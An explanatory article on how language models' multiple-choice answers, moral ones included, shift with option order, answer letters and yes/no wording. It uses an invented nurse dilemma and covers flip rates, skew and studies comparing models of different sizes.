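# Option-position and answer-label preferences in language models' moral choices, by model size

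## What position and label preferences are and how they are counted

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To find out what a model favours on a moral question, researchers often give it a list of options and ask it to pick one. This format, which comes from school tests and opinion surveys, makes answers easy to count, but it also introduces features unrelated to morality. One option has to come first, each option usually has a letter or number, and a yes-or-no question allows only two words as answers. Any of these features can affect the choice. For example, a model may pick an option partly because it is listed first, then pick the other option when the order is reversed. The following sections cover whether this tendency weakens as models grow, which depends on what exactly researchers count.

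### One dilemma in two orders

Take an invented case. A nurse learns that a colleague, who is also a friend, has been taking painkillers from the ward's stock. The model reads the story and then this:

> What should the nurse do? Answer with A or B.
> (A) Report the colleague to the ward manager.
> (B) Talk to the colleague in private first.

In a fresh conversation, with no trace of the earlier one, the model reads the same story with the two contents exchanged:

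> What should the nurse do? Answer with A or B.
> (A) Talk to the colleague in private first.
> (B) Report the colleague to the ward manager.

If the model picks reporting both times (A, then B) or the private talk both times (B, then A), its answer is stable. If it gives the same letter both times, it has picked the first-printed option twice (A, then A) or the second-printed option twice (B, then B), and so has recommended two different actions. The question then counts as flipped.

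A real flip can look like a steady answer because the model keeps choosing the same letter. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports an example from a set of questions about social stereotypes. A model named Laya answered "A" with probability 0.83 when A stood for poor people and 0.84 when A stood for rich people, so its choice switched from one group to the other.

A *position preference* is a tendency to choose the option in a particular place in a list, regardless of what it says. The preferred place varies between models. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to pick out their own writing from a list. Claude 3 Opus tended to choose the last option, and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position preference with two options, but strongly preferred options towards the end of the list when there were three or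 five.

### Telling the place from the letter

A model that answers A twice in the nurse case may favour either the first position or the letter A. Swapping the options' contents cannot distinguish the two, because an option that moves from the first position to the second also moves from A to B. A *label preference* is a tendency to choose the option with a given label, regardless of its content or position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions in a multiple-choice test of teaching knowledge and found that some models avoided D, but could not determine whether the letter or the last position was the cause.

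The remedy is to print the letters out of order, with (B) above (A). Four arrangements of the nurse case then pull the explanations apart:

| Printed first | Printed second | Always the first place | Always the letter A | Always reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Report | (B) Talk | A | A | A |
| (A) Talk | (B) Report | A | A | B |
| (B) Report | (A) Talk | B | A | B |
| (B) Talk | (A) Report | B | A | A |

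In the top two rows a pure position preference and a pure label preference give identical answers. They part only in the bottom two.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated position preferences from label preferences on factual tests. They measured how much a model's success rate varied with the letter of the correct answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, this variation was 5.5 on a general-knowledge test. It was still 5.1 when the letters were shuffled so that they no longer matched positions, but fell to 1.0 when the letters were removed and the model wrote out its chosen option. Most of that model's preference was therefore for letters. Several other models still showed a clear preference without letters, which suggests that they favored certain positions. Shuffling the letters also lowered accuracy from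 67.2% to 63.9%, probably because a list lettered B, D, A, C is odd to read. Most studies swap only the contents of the options and leave the letters in place, so they measure position and label preferences together.

### Yes-or-no questions

The nurse's choice can also take the form "Do you approve of reporting the colleague? Answer yes or no." A model may then show an *answer-word preference*, a tendency to say "yes" or to say "no" whichever action the question asks about. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a "yes" to such a question is at once a verdict in favour, a particular word, and the option that the instruction names first.

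Huang separates them by changing one feature at a time. Replacing "approve" with "oppose" makes "no" the answer that favours reporting, so a model that answers "no" to both versions is following the word rather than the issue. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" reverses the order of the answers but leaves the question the same. Huang also uses neutral codes ("A" for yes, "B" for no), because a preference for the affirmative verdict, called verdict attachment, can remain even when wording and order are balanced.

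### Counting the flips

*Counterbalancing* means asking each question in every arrangement, so that each option appears equally often in each place and under each label. For two options with fixed letters, this takes two versions. Four options have 24 possible orders, so researchers often use only the four rotations (ABCD, DABC and so on), which put every option once in every place but miss some answers that change with order. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) ran a group of models through all 24 orders and found that answers to 47% of questions changed in at least one order, compared with 38% under the rotations alone.

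The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes when only the order or labels of the options change. In an example from Ok and colleagues, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A under all four rotations of the options, but "heat" was option A in only one of them, so the model was right once and wrong three times. The question counts as a flip because the chosen content changed, even though the letter stayed the same.

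The *skew* is how unevenly the answers to the flipped questions spread over places or labels, which the flip rate does not record. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas in both orders. It chooses the same content both times in 80 of them, the first-printed option both times in 15, and the second-printed option both times in 5. The flip rate is 20%. The 80 stable dilemmas contribute equally to both places, because the chosen content is printed once in each, so any imbalance comes from the 20 that flipped. Three quarters of the answers to those 20 fall on the first place. Over all 200 answers, the first place gets 110, or 55%.

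Ok and colleagues prove that, under counterbalancing, the unevenness of all the answers, measured as a standard deviation, always equals the flip rate times the skew (here 0.05 = 0.20 × 0.25). If a model's 20 flips split ten and ten, its answers would be 50–50 overall, but it would still have changed its recommendation on a fifth of the dilemmas.

Many models draw their replies partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers even when the order of the options doesn't change. A flip rate from sampled replies therefore needs to be compared with how often answers change when the same order is repeated. When Ok and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna factual questions twice, 16.8% of its answers changed with the options in the same order and 21.0% changed with them in a different order. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 1.7% and 1.6%, so order had no visible effect.

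### Model size and the reading of answers

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of *parameters*, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The 41 models in the main experiments of Ok and colleagues have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so comparisons among those models have to rely on product tiers or release dates.

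Models of different sizes can also differ in how they were trained. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. A *chat model* has had further training to follow instructions and please users. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, comes in both forms at 8 billion and at 70 billion parameters. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model mixes the effect of size with that of the extra training.

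Researchers read a model's answer in two main ways. With an open-weight model, they can compare the next-token probabilities of "A" and "B", which gives a graded result from a single pass. With many closed models, they have only the written reply, which may be one letter or may follow a stretch of reasoning. The two methods can give different results. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used next-token probabilities in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, but note that treating them as the model's preference is an assumption. The probabilities come before any reasoning, and models that reason before they answer sometimes reach other conclusions.

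### The gap and the pull

The strength of a preference is mathematically related to the number of flips. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. With only two labels, the probability of one label is logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where x is that label's score minus the other's. This probability is 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) splits the score difference into a part that depends on what the options offer and a constant bonus for the option listed first.

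Call the part that depends on content the *gap* and the bonus the *pull*. The gap expresses the model's *stance*, what it prefers on the content of the question apart from the form of the answer. The chance of choosing an option is then

- logistic(gap + pull) when the option stands in the favoured place, and
- logistic(gap − pull) when it does not.

Suppose the model leans towards reporting the colleague, and the pull towards its favoured position is 1. With a gap of 2, the chance of choosing "report" is logistic(2 + 1) = 0.95 when that option is in the favoured position and logistic(2 − 1) = 0.73 when it is in the other, so reporting is the more likely answer either way. With a gap of 0.5, the chances are logistic(1.5) = 0.82 and logistic(−0.5) = 0.38, so the more likely answer flips when the options swap places. This happens whenever the pull is larger than the gap.

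A lower flip count in a larger model does not by itself show that the position preference has weakened. Suppose a small model has a gap of 0.5 and a pull of 1 on the nurse case, and a larger model does not flip on it. The larger model may have a gap of 2 and the same pull, or it may have the same gap of 0.5 and a pull of only 0.25, which gives probabilities of 0.68 and 0.56 in the two orders. The position preference has weakened only in the second case. Where probabilities are available, they can distinguish the two cases, because the scores (the logarithm of the odds) in the two orders differ by exactly twice the pull. Huang fits a closely related model to written answers, using dilemmas on which a model's stance ranges from firm to nearly even, and warns that a set of firmly decided questions would make almost any model look free of bias.

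The idea behind this model predates the formula. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) conjectured that a flip requires both uncertainty between the leading options and a positional preference. Later measurements are consistent with this. Ok and colleagues found that, for a typical pairing of model and test, the top two options were closer in a randomly drawn flipping question than in a randomly drawn stable one about 85% of the time. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used lists of 20 options and found that in over 90% of flips, at least one of the two answers was among the model's top three candidates.

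Treating a model's letter preference as constant across questions is a simplification. If it were constant, estimating the average preference and subtracting it would stop the flips. When Ok and colleagues did this, the skew fell but the flip rate hardly changed. They do not establish why, but a preference that varies from question to question would produce that result.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend the wider-gap explanation in *Utility Engineering*. They asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and a sum of money, with the options in both orders. It chose the car both times when the sum was $1,000 and the money both times when it was $10,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. They report that such order effects become rare in larger models and connect this with more confident preferences, or wider gaps in the terms used here. They interpret "always A" as a sign of indifference,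 but the answers support only the weaker conclusion that at $3,000 the gap between the options was smaller than the pull toward "A".

The results in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) are harder to interpret. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 judged which of two arguments was better, with each pair shown in both orders. Where human raters saw almost no difference in quality, the 31-billion-parameter version flipped on 16.6% of pairs and the "4B" version on 35.1%. Where people strongly preferred one argument, the rates were 2.6% and 22.7%. The larger model flips less even on pairs that people find equally close. But pairs that are close for people may not be close for a model, and the smaller model may barely distinguish between arguments that people rate very differently.

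### Why moral questions are a hard case

Many moral questions are *close calls*, where a model favours one option only slightly, so a modest preference for a position or label is enough to decide the answer. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, presenting every pair in both orders. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles at one of six levels of severity, which gave 30 sets of comparisons, one for each model at each level. In 26 sets, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or the way the answers failed to form a ranking. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other.

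Moral questions also lack an answer key. On a factual test, a flip means at least one answer was wrong, and researchers can measure how accuracy changes as the correct option moves down the list. In the nurse case, neither answer is known to be right, so researchers can only compare the model's answers across orders. Even a stable answer may be no better than an unstable one. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the small Gemma model to argue moral cases, rewarding it for arguments that it rated as good. Its flip rate on ambiguous dilemmas fell from 14.3% to 6.6%, but its tendency to side with whoever told the story hardly changed, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals dropped from 56.5% to 53.4%.

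## Factual test questions, from 1.7 billion parameters to over a trillion

The widest recent comparison of model sizes, covering models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, uses school-style test questions rather than moral dilemmas. Because test questions have known answers, researchers can move the correct option to different positions and see whether a model's accuracy changes. Most of the experiments below use MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects, including chemistry, law and abstract algebra.

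### The first experiments, in 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka compared two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and the newer GPT-4, to see whether size affects sensitivity to option order. Using the answer key, they worked out what each model would score if every question had its options in the most favourable order for that model, and in the least favourable. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 scored 84.3% in the original order. Reordering could lower that to 71.7% or raise it to 94.6%, a range of 22.9 points. InstructGPT's range was 43.1 points, and it was also wider than GPT-4's on the other four tests.

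This comparison is weak evidence about size because the two models also differ in training, and GPT-4 answered more questions correctly. A question that a model gets right in every order adds nothing to the range, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that the range rose with the error rate. On abstract algebra, where GPT-4 answered only 57% of questions correctly in the original order, its range reached 53 points.

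A month later, Zheng and colleagues ran a simpler test on 20 models, most of them from open-weight families with several sizes. They moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama 30B, an early Meta model, scored 68.2% on MMLU when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Llama 2 70B scored between 61.5% and 68.6%, whichever letter was correct.

Zheng and colleagues compared models by the standard deviation of their accuracy across the letters of the correct answer, the measure on which gpt-3.5-turbo scored 5.5. On MMLU, it fell with size among base models, from 18.5 at 7 billion parameters to 8.3 at 65 billion for Llama, and from 23.0 at 7 billion to 4.1 at 70 billion for Llama 2. It hardly changed for the chat versions of Llama 2, at 13.5 for 7 billion, 14.3 for 13 billion and 12.8 for 70 billion. But on CommonsenseQA it fell from 15.2 to 3.1 for the same chat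 models, so the apparent effect of size depended on the test. Models from the same family also favoured different letters, although they were trained on the same data.

Shuffling and then removing the letters had suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had a label preference. Zheng and colleagues also removed the letters for the open-weight models and compared the probabilities of the options' full texts. The variation fell from 17.4 to 2.6 for Llama 13B but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for Llama 30B. It rose slightly for Llama 2 70B, from 4.1 to 4.9, perhaps because the model's label and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

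Without letters, the four Llama models scored 5.2, 2.6, 7.0 and 3.6 in order of size. These scores show no trend, so the decline with size in that family was mostly a decline in label preference. Llama 2's scores without letters still fell with size, from 11.2 to 9.6 to 4.9. Removing the letters also changed how the researchers read the answers, and accuracy dropped by 2.1 points on average, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the letters.

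In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) further trained the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, then moved the correct answers. On MMLU, accuracy shifted by an average of 7.7 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger. On CommonsenseQA, it shifted by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. They concluded that there was no fixed relation between size and the preference.

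### From 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters

All of these models are now old, and none of the open ones exceeds 70 billion parameters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the answer-moving test to much larger models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran every MMLU question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, and recorded the accuracy range, which is the difference between the best and worst of the four accuracies. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the range combines the effects of position and label preferences.

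Each model worked under four kinds of prompt. In one, it answered directly. In another, it answered directly after reading five solved examples. The third prompt added "Let's think step by step", and the fourth gave five examples with their reasoning written out. The accuracy ranges, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Parameters | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
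|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
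| GPT-5.2 | not published | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that "scaling up model size can significantly mitigate this issue". The smallest model's result supports this conclusion. With direct answers and no examples, that model's range is 15.3 points, more than twice that of the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Above 8 billion parameters, the direct-answer figures show no such decline. Qwen3-32B has a wider range than Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-235B has a wider range than either. DeepSeek-V4, at 1.6 trillion parameters, has a range of 8.1 points, close to that of Qwen3-32B and five times that of its smaller predecessor. Across the six models from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V4, the rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy range is 0.03. These reversals are too large to be sampling noise, because with about 14,000 questions per run, the standard error of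 each accuracy is below half a point.

The same pattern appears in another of Li and colleagues' tasks, in which a model had to find an answer in one of 20 documents. Averaged over four languages, the accuracy range fell from 8.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 4.1 at 8 billion. For all the larger models, it was between 2.2 and 4.1.

Parameter counts mean different things in different rows of the table. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shows how large the difference can be in several open models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion but uses 32 billion, the same number as a dense 32-billion-parameter model.

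Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B and the DeepSeek models are mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B and the dense Qwen3-32B have almost the same total number of parameters, but after five examples their accuracy ranges are 19.8 and 3.4 points. That would make sense if the number of parameters in use matters more than the total, but one pair of models can't establish this. Counting only the parameters in use still wouldn't make the direct-answer ranges shrink steadily with size, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are both dense and the larger one has the wider range.

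The solved examples had a strong effect, so a model's figure depends partly on the prompt. With the examples included, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Adding them raised the range of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1.6 to 10.1 points but lowered that of Qwen3-32B from 7.8 to 3.4. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce a preference, for instance when their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters.

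A large model with a small range in English may have a much larger one in another language. Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with 1,425 questions in each. The average range over these languages was again larger for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B (18.1 points), than for the largest, DeepSeek-V4 (2.6). But Qwen3-32B had a range of 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2 had a range of 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

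### Reasoning before the answer

The step-by-step column seems to support the claim about size much better. Without examples, the accuracy range falls from 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, with only a few small reversals. However, all the figures in that column are low. Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning has a smaller range than Qwen3-235B without it, so reasoning reduced the range more here than using a model over a hundred times as large did.

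Reasoning didn't always have this effect. When Zheng and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023 to think step by step, its variation across letters fell only from 5.5 to 4.5. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 had its widest range in English, 8.1 points, when the prompt included five examples with reasoning.

Newer models can produce a long chain of thought without such a prompt. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had a smaller accuracy range in this thinking mode than in its standard mode. They describe thinking models as almost immune to the preference, but they tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 on multiple-choice questions, and DeepSeek-V4's range was already small in standard mode.

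Ku tested eight more models of this type on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled, and reasoned before each answer. For the six models with at least 32 billion parameters or an unpublished size, answers changed between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. For the other two, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the figures were 30% and 25%. None of the eight models showed a significant preference for any letter.

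Many of the small models' answers that changed after shuffling would probably have changed anyway. In a separate experiment, Ku sampled five answers to every question without changing the order of the options. The two small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of questions, compared with 89% to 95% for the others. The small models were also trained differently from the others, because DeepSeek made them by teaching existing models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

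Equal accuracy in all four positions can hide frequent flips, just as an even split of answers can. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions under all four rotations of the options. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned first, its overall accuracy was 6.5 points higher than when it answered directly, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81. But it still flipped on 53.3% of questions, compared with 54.7% when it answered directly, a difference within the margin of error.

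Stronger models can also have similar accuracy across option positions and still flip often. Claude Haiku 4.5, answering directly, had a standard deviation of only 0.42 but flipped on 22.5% of the questions. Reasoning did lower GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate, from 20.3% to 13.1%.

Ok and colleagues show that a model's accuracies in any two orders can differ by no more than its flip rate. The accuracy ranges from Li and colleagues therefore give only a minimum for each model's flip rate. Qwen3-1.7B's range of 15.3 points means that it flipped on at least 15.3% of the questions, and the 1.5-point range of DeepSeek-V4 with reasoning means that it flipped on at least 1.5%.

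### How one score combines flips and skew

Many studies report a single number for how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the letters. Under counterbalancing, this number equals the flip rate times the skew, because only flipped questions can make the total uneven. With four options, stable questions contribute a quarter of their answers to each letter.

Write F for the flip rate, g for the share of the flipped questions' answers that fall on a given letter, and f for the share of all answers that fall on it. Then

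f = (1 − F) × ¼ + F × g,

and subtracting a quarter from both sides gives

f − ¼ = F × (g − ¼).

For every letter, the departure from an even share among all answers is F times the departure among the flipped ones. The standard deviation across the letters therefore shrinks by the same factor, so that

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × skew.

Two very different models can end up with the same score. In this invented example, Model P flips often with a mild lean towards A and B, and Model Q flips rarely but then nearly always answers A:

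| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Flipped questions: answers on A, B, C, D | 35%, 35%, 15%, 15% | 94%, 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Skew | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| All questions: answers on A, B, C, D | 29%, 29%, 21%, 21% | 31.9%, 22.7%, 22.7%, 22.7% |
| Unevenness of all answers | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Model P changes its recommendation on four questions in ten and Model Q on one in ten, a difference that someone relying on them for advice would notice. Ok and colleagues found a real example of such a pair. Qwen2.5 72B on a test of physical common sense and Llama 3.2 3B on a test of logic had almost equal scores but opposite combinations of the two factors.

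Across the 41 models and 12 tests, more accurate models flipped much less often. The rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, where −1 would mean that every increase in accuracy came with a lower flip rate. The correlation between accuracy and skew was only −0.33, so when more accurate models do flip, their answers may lean towards particular letters almost as strongly as those of weaker models.

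Larger models are usually more accurate, so a lower score in a larger model most likely reflects fewer flips, which can come from wider gaps as well as from a weaker pull. This inference is indirect because Ok and colleagues correlated the two factors with accuracy, not parameter count. But when they compared model sizes within families, the overall score and the flip rate changed in opposite directions in only about 6% of comparisons.

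Disagreement was much more common in comparisons of a base model with its further-trained release, at 30% of pairs, or 16% when both changes were statistically clear. The releases usually flipped less, but in some of them the remaining flips leaned so much more strongly towards certain letters that the combined score went up. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model on the combined score alone could therefore get the direction wrong.

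The skew measures how consistently the flips favour the same letters, so it does not directly measure the pull in the gap-and-pull model. If a model had a constant pull towards A on two-option questions, it would choose A in both orders on every flipped question. The skew would then be at its maximum whether the pull was strong or weak, and a stronger pull would instead cause more flips. The skew also rises as the average probabilities that a model gives to the letters become more uneven, with a rank correlation of 0.75 on separate sets of questions.

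Answer flips can become both rarer and less one-sided as size increases, at least among very small models. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, showed 1,200 questions to Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B in eight orders. The smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of them and the larger on 55%. The total departure of their answers from an even split fell from 0.15 in the smaller model to 0.07 in the larger. Some of that decline comes from the drop in flips, but dividing by the flip rates still leaves about 0.19 and 0.12, so the larger model's flips were also less one-sided. The results from Li and colleagues also show a clear improvement at the bottom of the size range.

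### What changes without a correct answer

The flip rate and the skew don't require an answer key, so they and the rule that connects them apply to moral questions in the same way. The accuracy range has no equivalent for moral questions.

The strong link between accuracy and flips doesn't transfer to dilemmas either, and part of it is arithmetic. Every flipped factual question includes at least one wrong answer, so a model with few wrong answers can flip on only a few questions. With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. Ok and colleagues found that on four-option tests where accuracy was above 75%, this ceiling alone could produce a correlation as strong as the one they observed. At lower accuracy the ceiling doesn't limit flips, yet the correlation was still −0.88, so something besides arithmetic connects accuracy and flips. Dilemmas have no such ceiling, so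 even the most capable model could in principle flip on every one.

Close calls probably matter in moral choices too. Ok and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model got wrong in every order, where accuracy could not explain any difference. In a typical case, if one question was drawn at random from those where the model's answer changed with the order and another from those where it didn't, the top two options were closer in the first question 76% of the time. A model can therefore be unsure and sensitive to order regardless of whether it is right.

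Model size may affect the number of close calls differently in moral questions than in factual ones. A larger model that has learned what a radiator gives off has a wide gap between "heat" and the other options, so their order hardly matters. In the nurse's case, a larger model may have learned more about both the danger to patients and what happens to staff after a colleague reports them. This could widen the gap between reporting and a private talk, or leave the two options as close as before.

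## Survey questions put to 43 models of different sizes

Survey questions, like moral dilemmas, have no answer key. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 survey questions to 43 models and varied the order of the options. The questions came from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, and covered topics such as sex, marital status, health insurance and income. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, not counting GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published. The study first appeared in June 2023, and its revised version includes models as recent as Llama 3, from 2024.

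Each prompt contained a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recorded the probability of each letter as the next token and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. They repeated this with the options in every possible order (720 orders for six options), keeping the letters in alphabetical order. For longer lists they used at most 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models at most 50, because OpenAI charges for each query.

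### A-bias

Their main measure of preference is *A-bias*, which compares how often a model chooses "A" with how often it would do so if the letters made no difference:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Here k is the number of options and P(A) is the probability of the letter A, averaged over the orders. Suppose a model is asked whether a person has health insurance, and it gives A a probability of 0.90 when A stands for "yes" and 0.80 when A stands for "no". P(A) is then 0.85, and the A-bias is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 in both orders gives A 0.90 and then 0.10, so its A-bias is zero even though it strongly favors "yes".

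The highest possible A-bias is 0.5 with two options and 0.75 with four. A value of zero doesn't rule out other preferences, since a model could choose A a quarter of the time and still favour D over B and C. Because A always came first in this experiment, the measure combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the first position.

All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which nearly always answered "A" whatever it stood for. Larger models did this less often. Chat models had about as much A-bias as base models, so training models to follow instructions did not remove it.

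Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to use the multiple-choice format, which requires a model to connect a letter with the text beside it. If so, the gap between small and large models partly reflects a skill that models acquire at a certain size, and this gap need not keep growing above that size. The test-question results of Li and colleagues fit this account, because the clearest improvement was also at the small end of the size range.

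### The letter or the first place

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a second experiment on five families of base models, shuffling the letters as well as the options to separate the two preferences. The models had significant preferences for certain letters and certain positions on most questions. Both kinds of preference were less common in larger models, but position preferences declined more, and label preferences remained common at every size. The preference for the letter A was generally stronger than the preference for the first position, especially in the smaller models.

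This result may be compatible with the factual tests of Zheng and colleagues, in which the decline with size in the Llama family was mostly a decline in label preference, because the two studies measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied, which depends on the strength of a preference. The survey experiment counted the questions on which a preference was statistically detectable, and its test was sensitive enough to detect small effects. A label preference could therefore weaken a great deal with size and still be detectable on most questions.

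Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues guessed that models favoured "A" because it is often the first word of English sentences. They tested this by replacing the label "B" with "I", an even more common opening word, and the small models switched to favouring "I". They then tried a set of letters that are about equally common in English, beginning with R, S and N. Label preferences became somewhat less common, but position preferences became much more common in both large and small models, so changing the labels did not make the answers neutral.

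These preferences only partly resemble those of people. In written questionnaires, people tend to favour options near the top of the list, which survey researchers call primacy. The models favoured the letter A even when it appeared further down. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that other work from the same period also found that models' response biases mostly differ from human ones.

### A size trend that disappears

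The study's most useful result for the question of size concerns how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. The measure is *normalized entropy*:

H = −(p<sub>1</sub> log p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>) / log k

The p's are the probabilities of the k options. H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. For two options, a 95–5 split gives an H of 0.29 and a 60–40 split gives 0.97.

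With the options in the census order, the entropy of base models' answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size on every question, although Americans answer these questions very differently. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, for instance, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A given model's answers were spread about as evenly on one of these questions as on the other. Entropy varied much more between models than between questions, which suggested that something other than the questions' content caused the differences.

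When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the different orders, the trend disappeared, and the base models' entropy was close to 1 at every size and on every question.

An invented pair of models shows how this can happen. Neither has any tendency towards "male" or "female", but both favour A, the small model strongly and the large one slightly:

| | Small model | Large model |
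|---|---|---|
| Probability of "male" when it is option A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "male" when it is option B | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Entropy in the census order ("male" first) | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Average probability of "male" over both orders | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy after order averaging | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher who used only the census order would conclude that the small model represents an almost entirely male population, and that making models larger brings them closer to the real balance of the sexes. From the question about births, where "yes" comes first, the same researcher would conclude that the small model represents a population in which 95% of people had a baby last year. Reversing the options would reverse both conclusions. A claim that larger models hold more balanced opinions, or that smaller ones hold firmer opinions, would be no better supported if it relied on a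 single option order.

Size still affected the preference for A, but not the content of the answers. In the gap-and-pull model, both invented models have a gap of zero, and their pulls are 2.9 and 0.4.

The real results support a similar reading for base models. A smaller A-bias in a larger model could come from a wider gap, but a wide gap combined with a weak pull would leave the averaged answers clearly uneven. The averaged answers of the larger base models were close to even, so their pull must have been weaker. This is more direct evidence than a falling flip rate, which either a wider gap or a weaker pull could produce.

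The inference has limits. Entropy changes little near its maximum, as the 60–40 split shows, so the larger models may have had small gaps that it didn't reveal. In the smallest models, a strong pull could have kept even a large gap from showing in the average. The finding of near-even averages applies only to base models.

Chat models' averaged answers varied more from question to question, so question content had some influence on them. They were still generally spread more evenly than the American census answers, and were closer to a uniform spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. Chat training clearly brought answers closer to the census only in the larger models.

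### What census questions can say about values

The census questions ask about the sex, income and health insurance of "this person" without describing anyone, and a language model has none of these itself. An even spread over the options may therefore be the most sensible answer. It doesn't show that a model has no view on a moral question, such as whether the nurse should report a colleague.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried several other prompts on the open models. For example, they asked "What is your sex?" or told the model to answer as if it lived in an American household. The results were much the same, so the wording of the original prompt didn't cause them. The objection that a model has no household to report on still applies.

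Census answers are still evidence of a label preference despite this objection. A model with no reason to choose "male" over "female" has no reason to choose A over B either, and the absence of relevant content makes the preference easier to see. But A-bias on census questions is likely to overstate how often the same preference would decide a moral choice. If a model has firm stances on some moral questions, a label preference that decides every census answer will have less effect on those questions.

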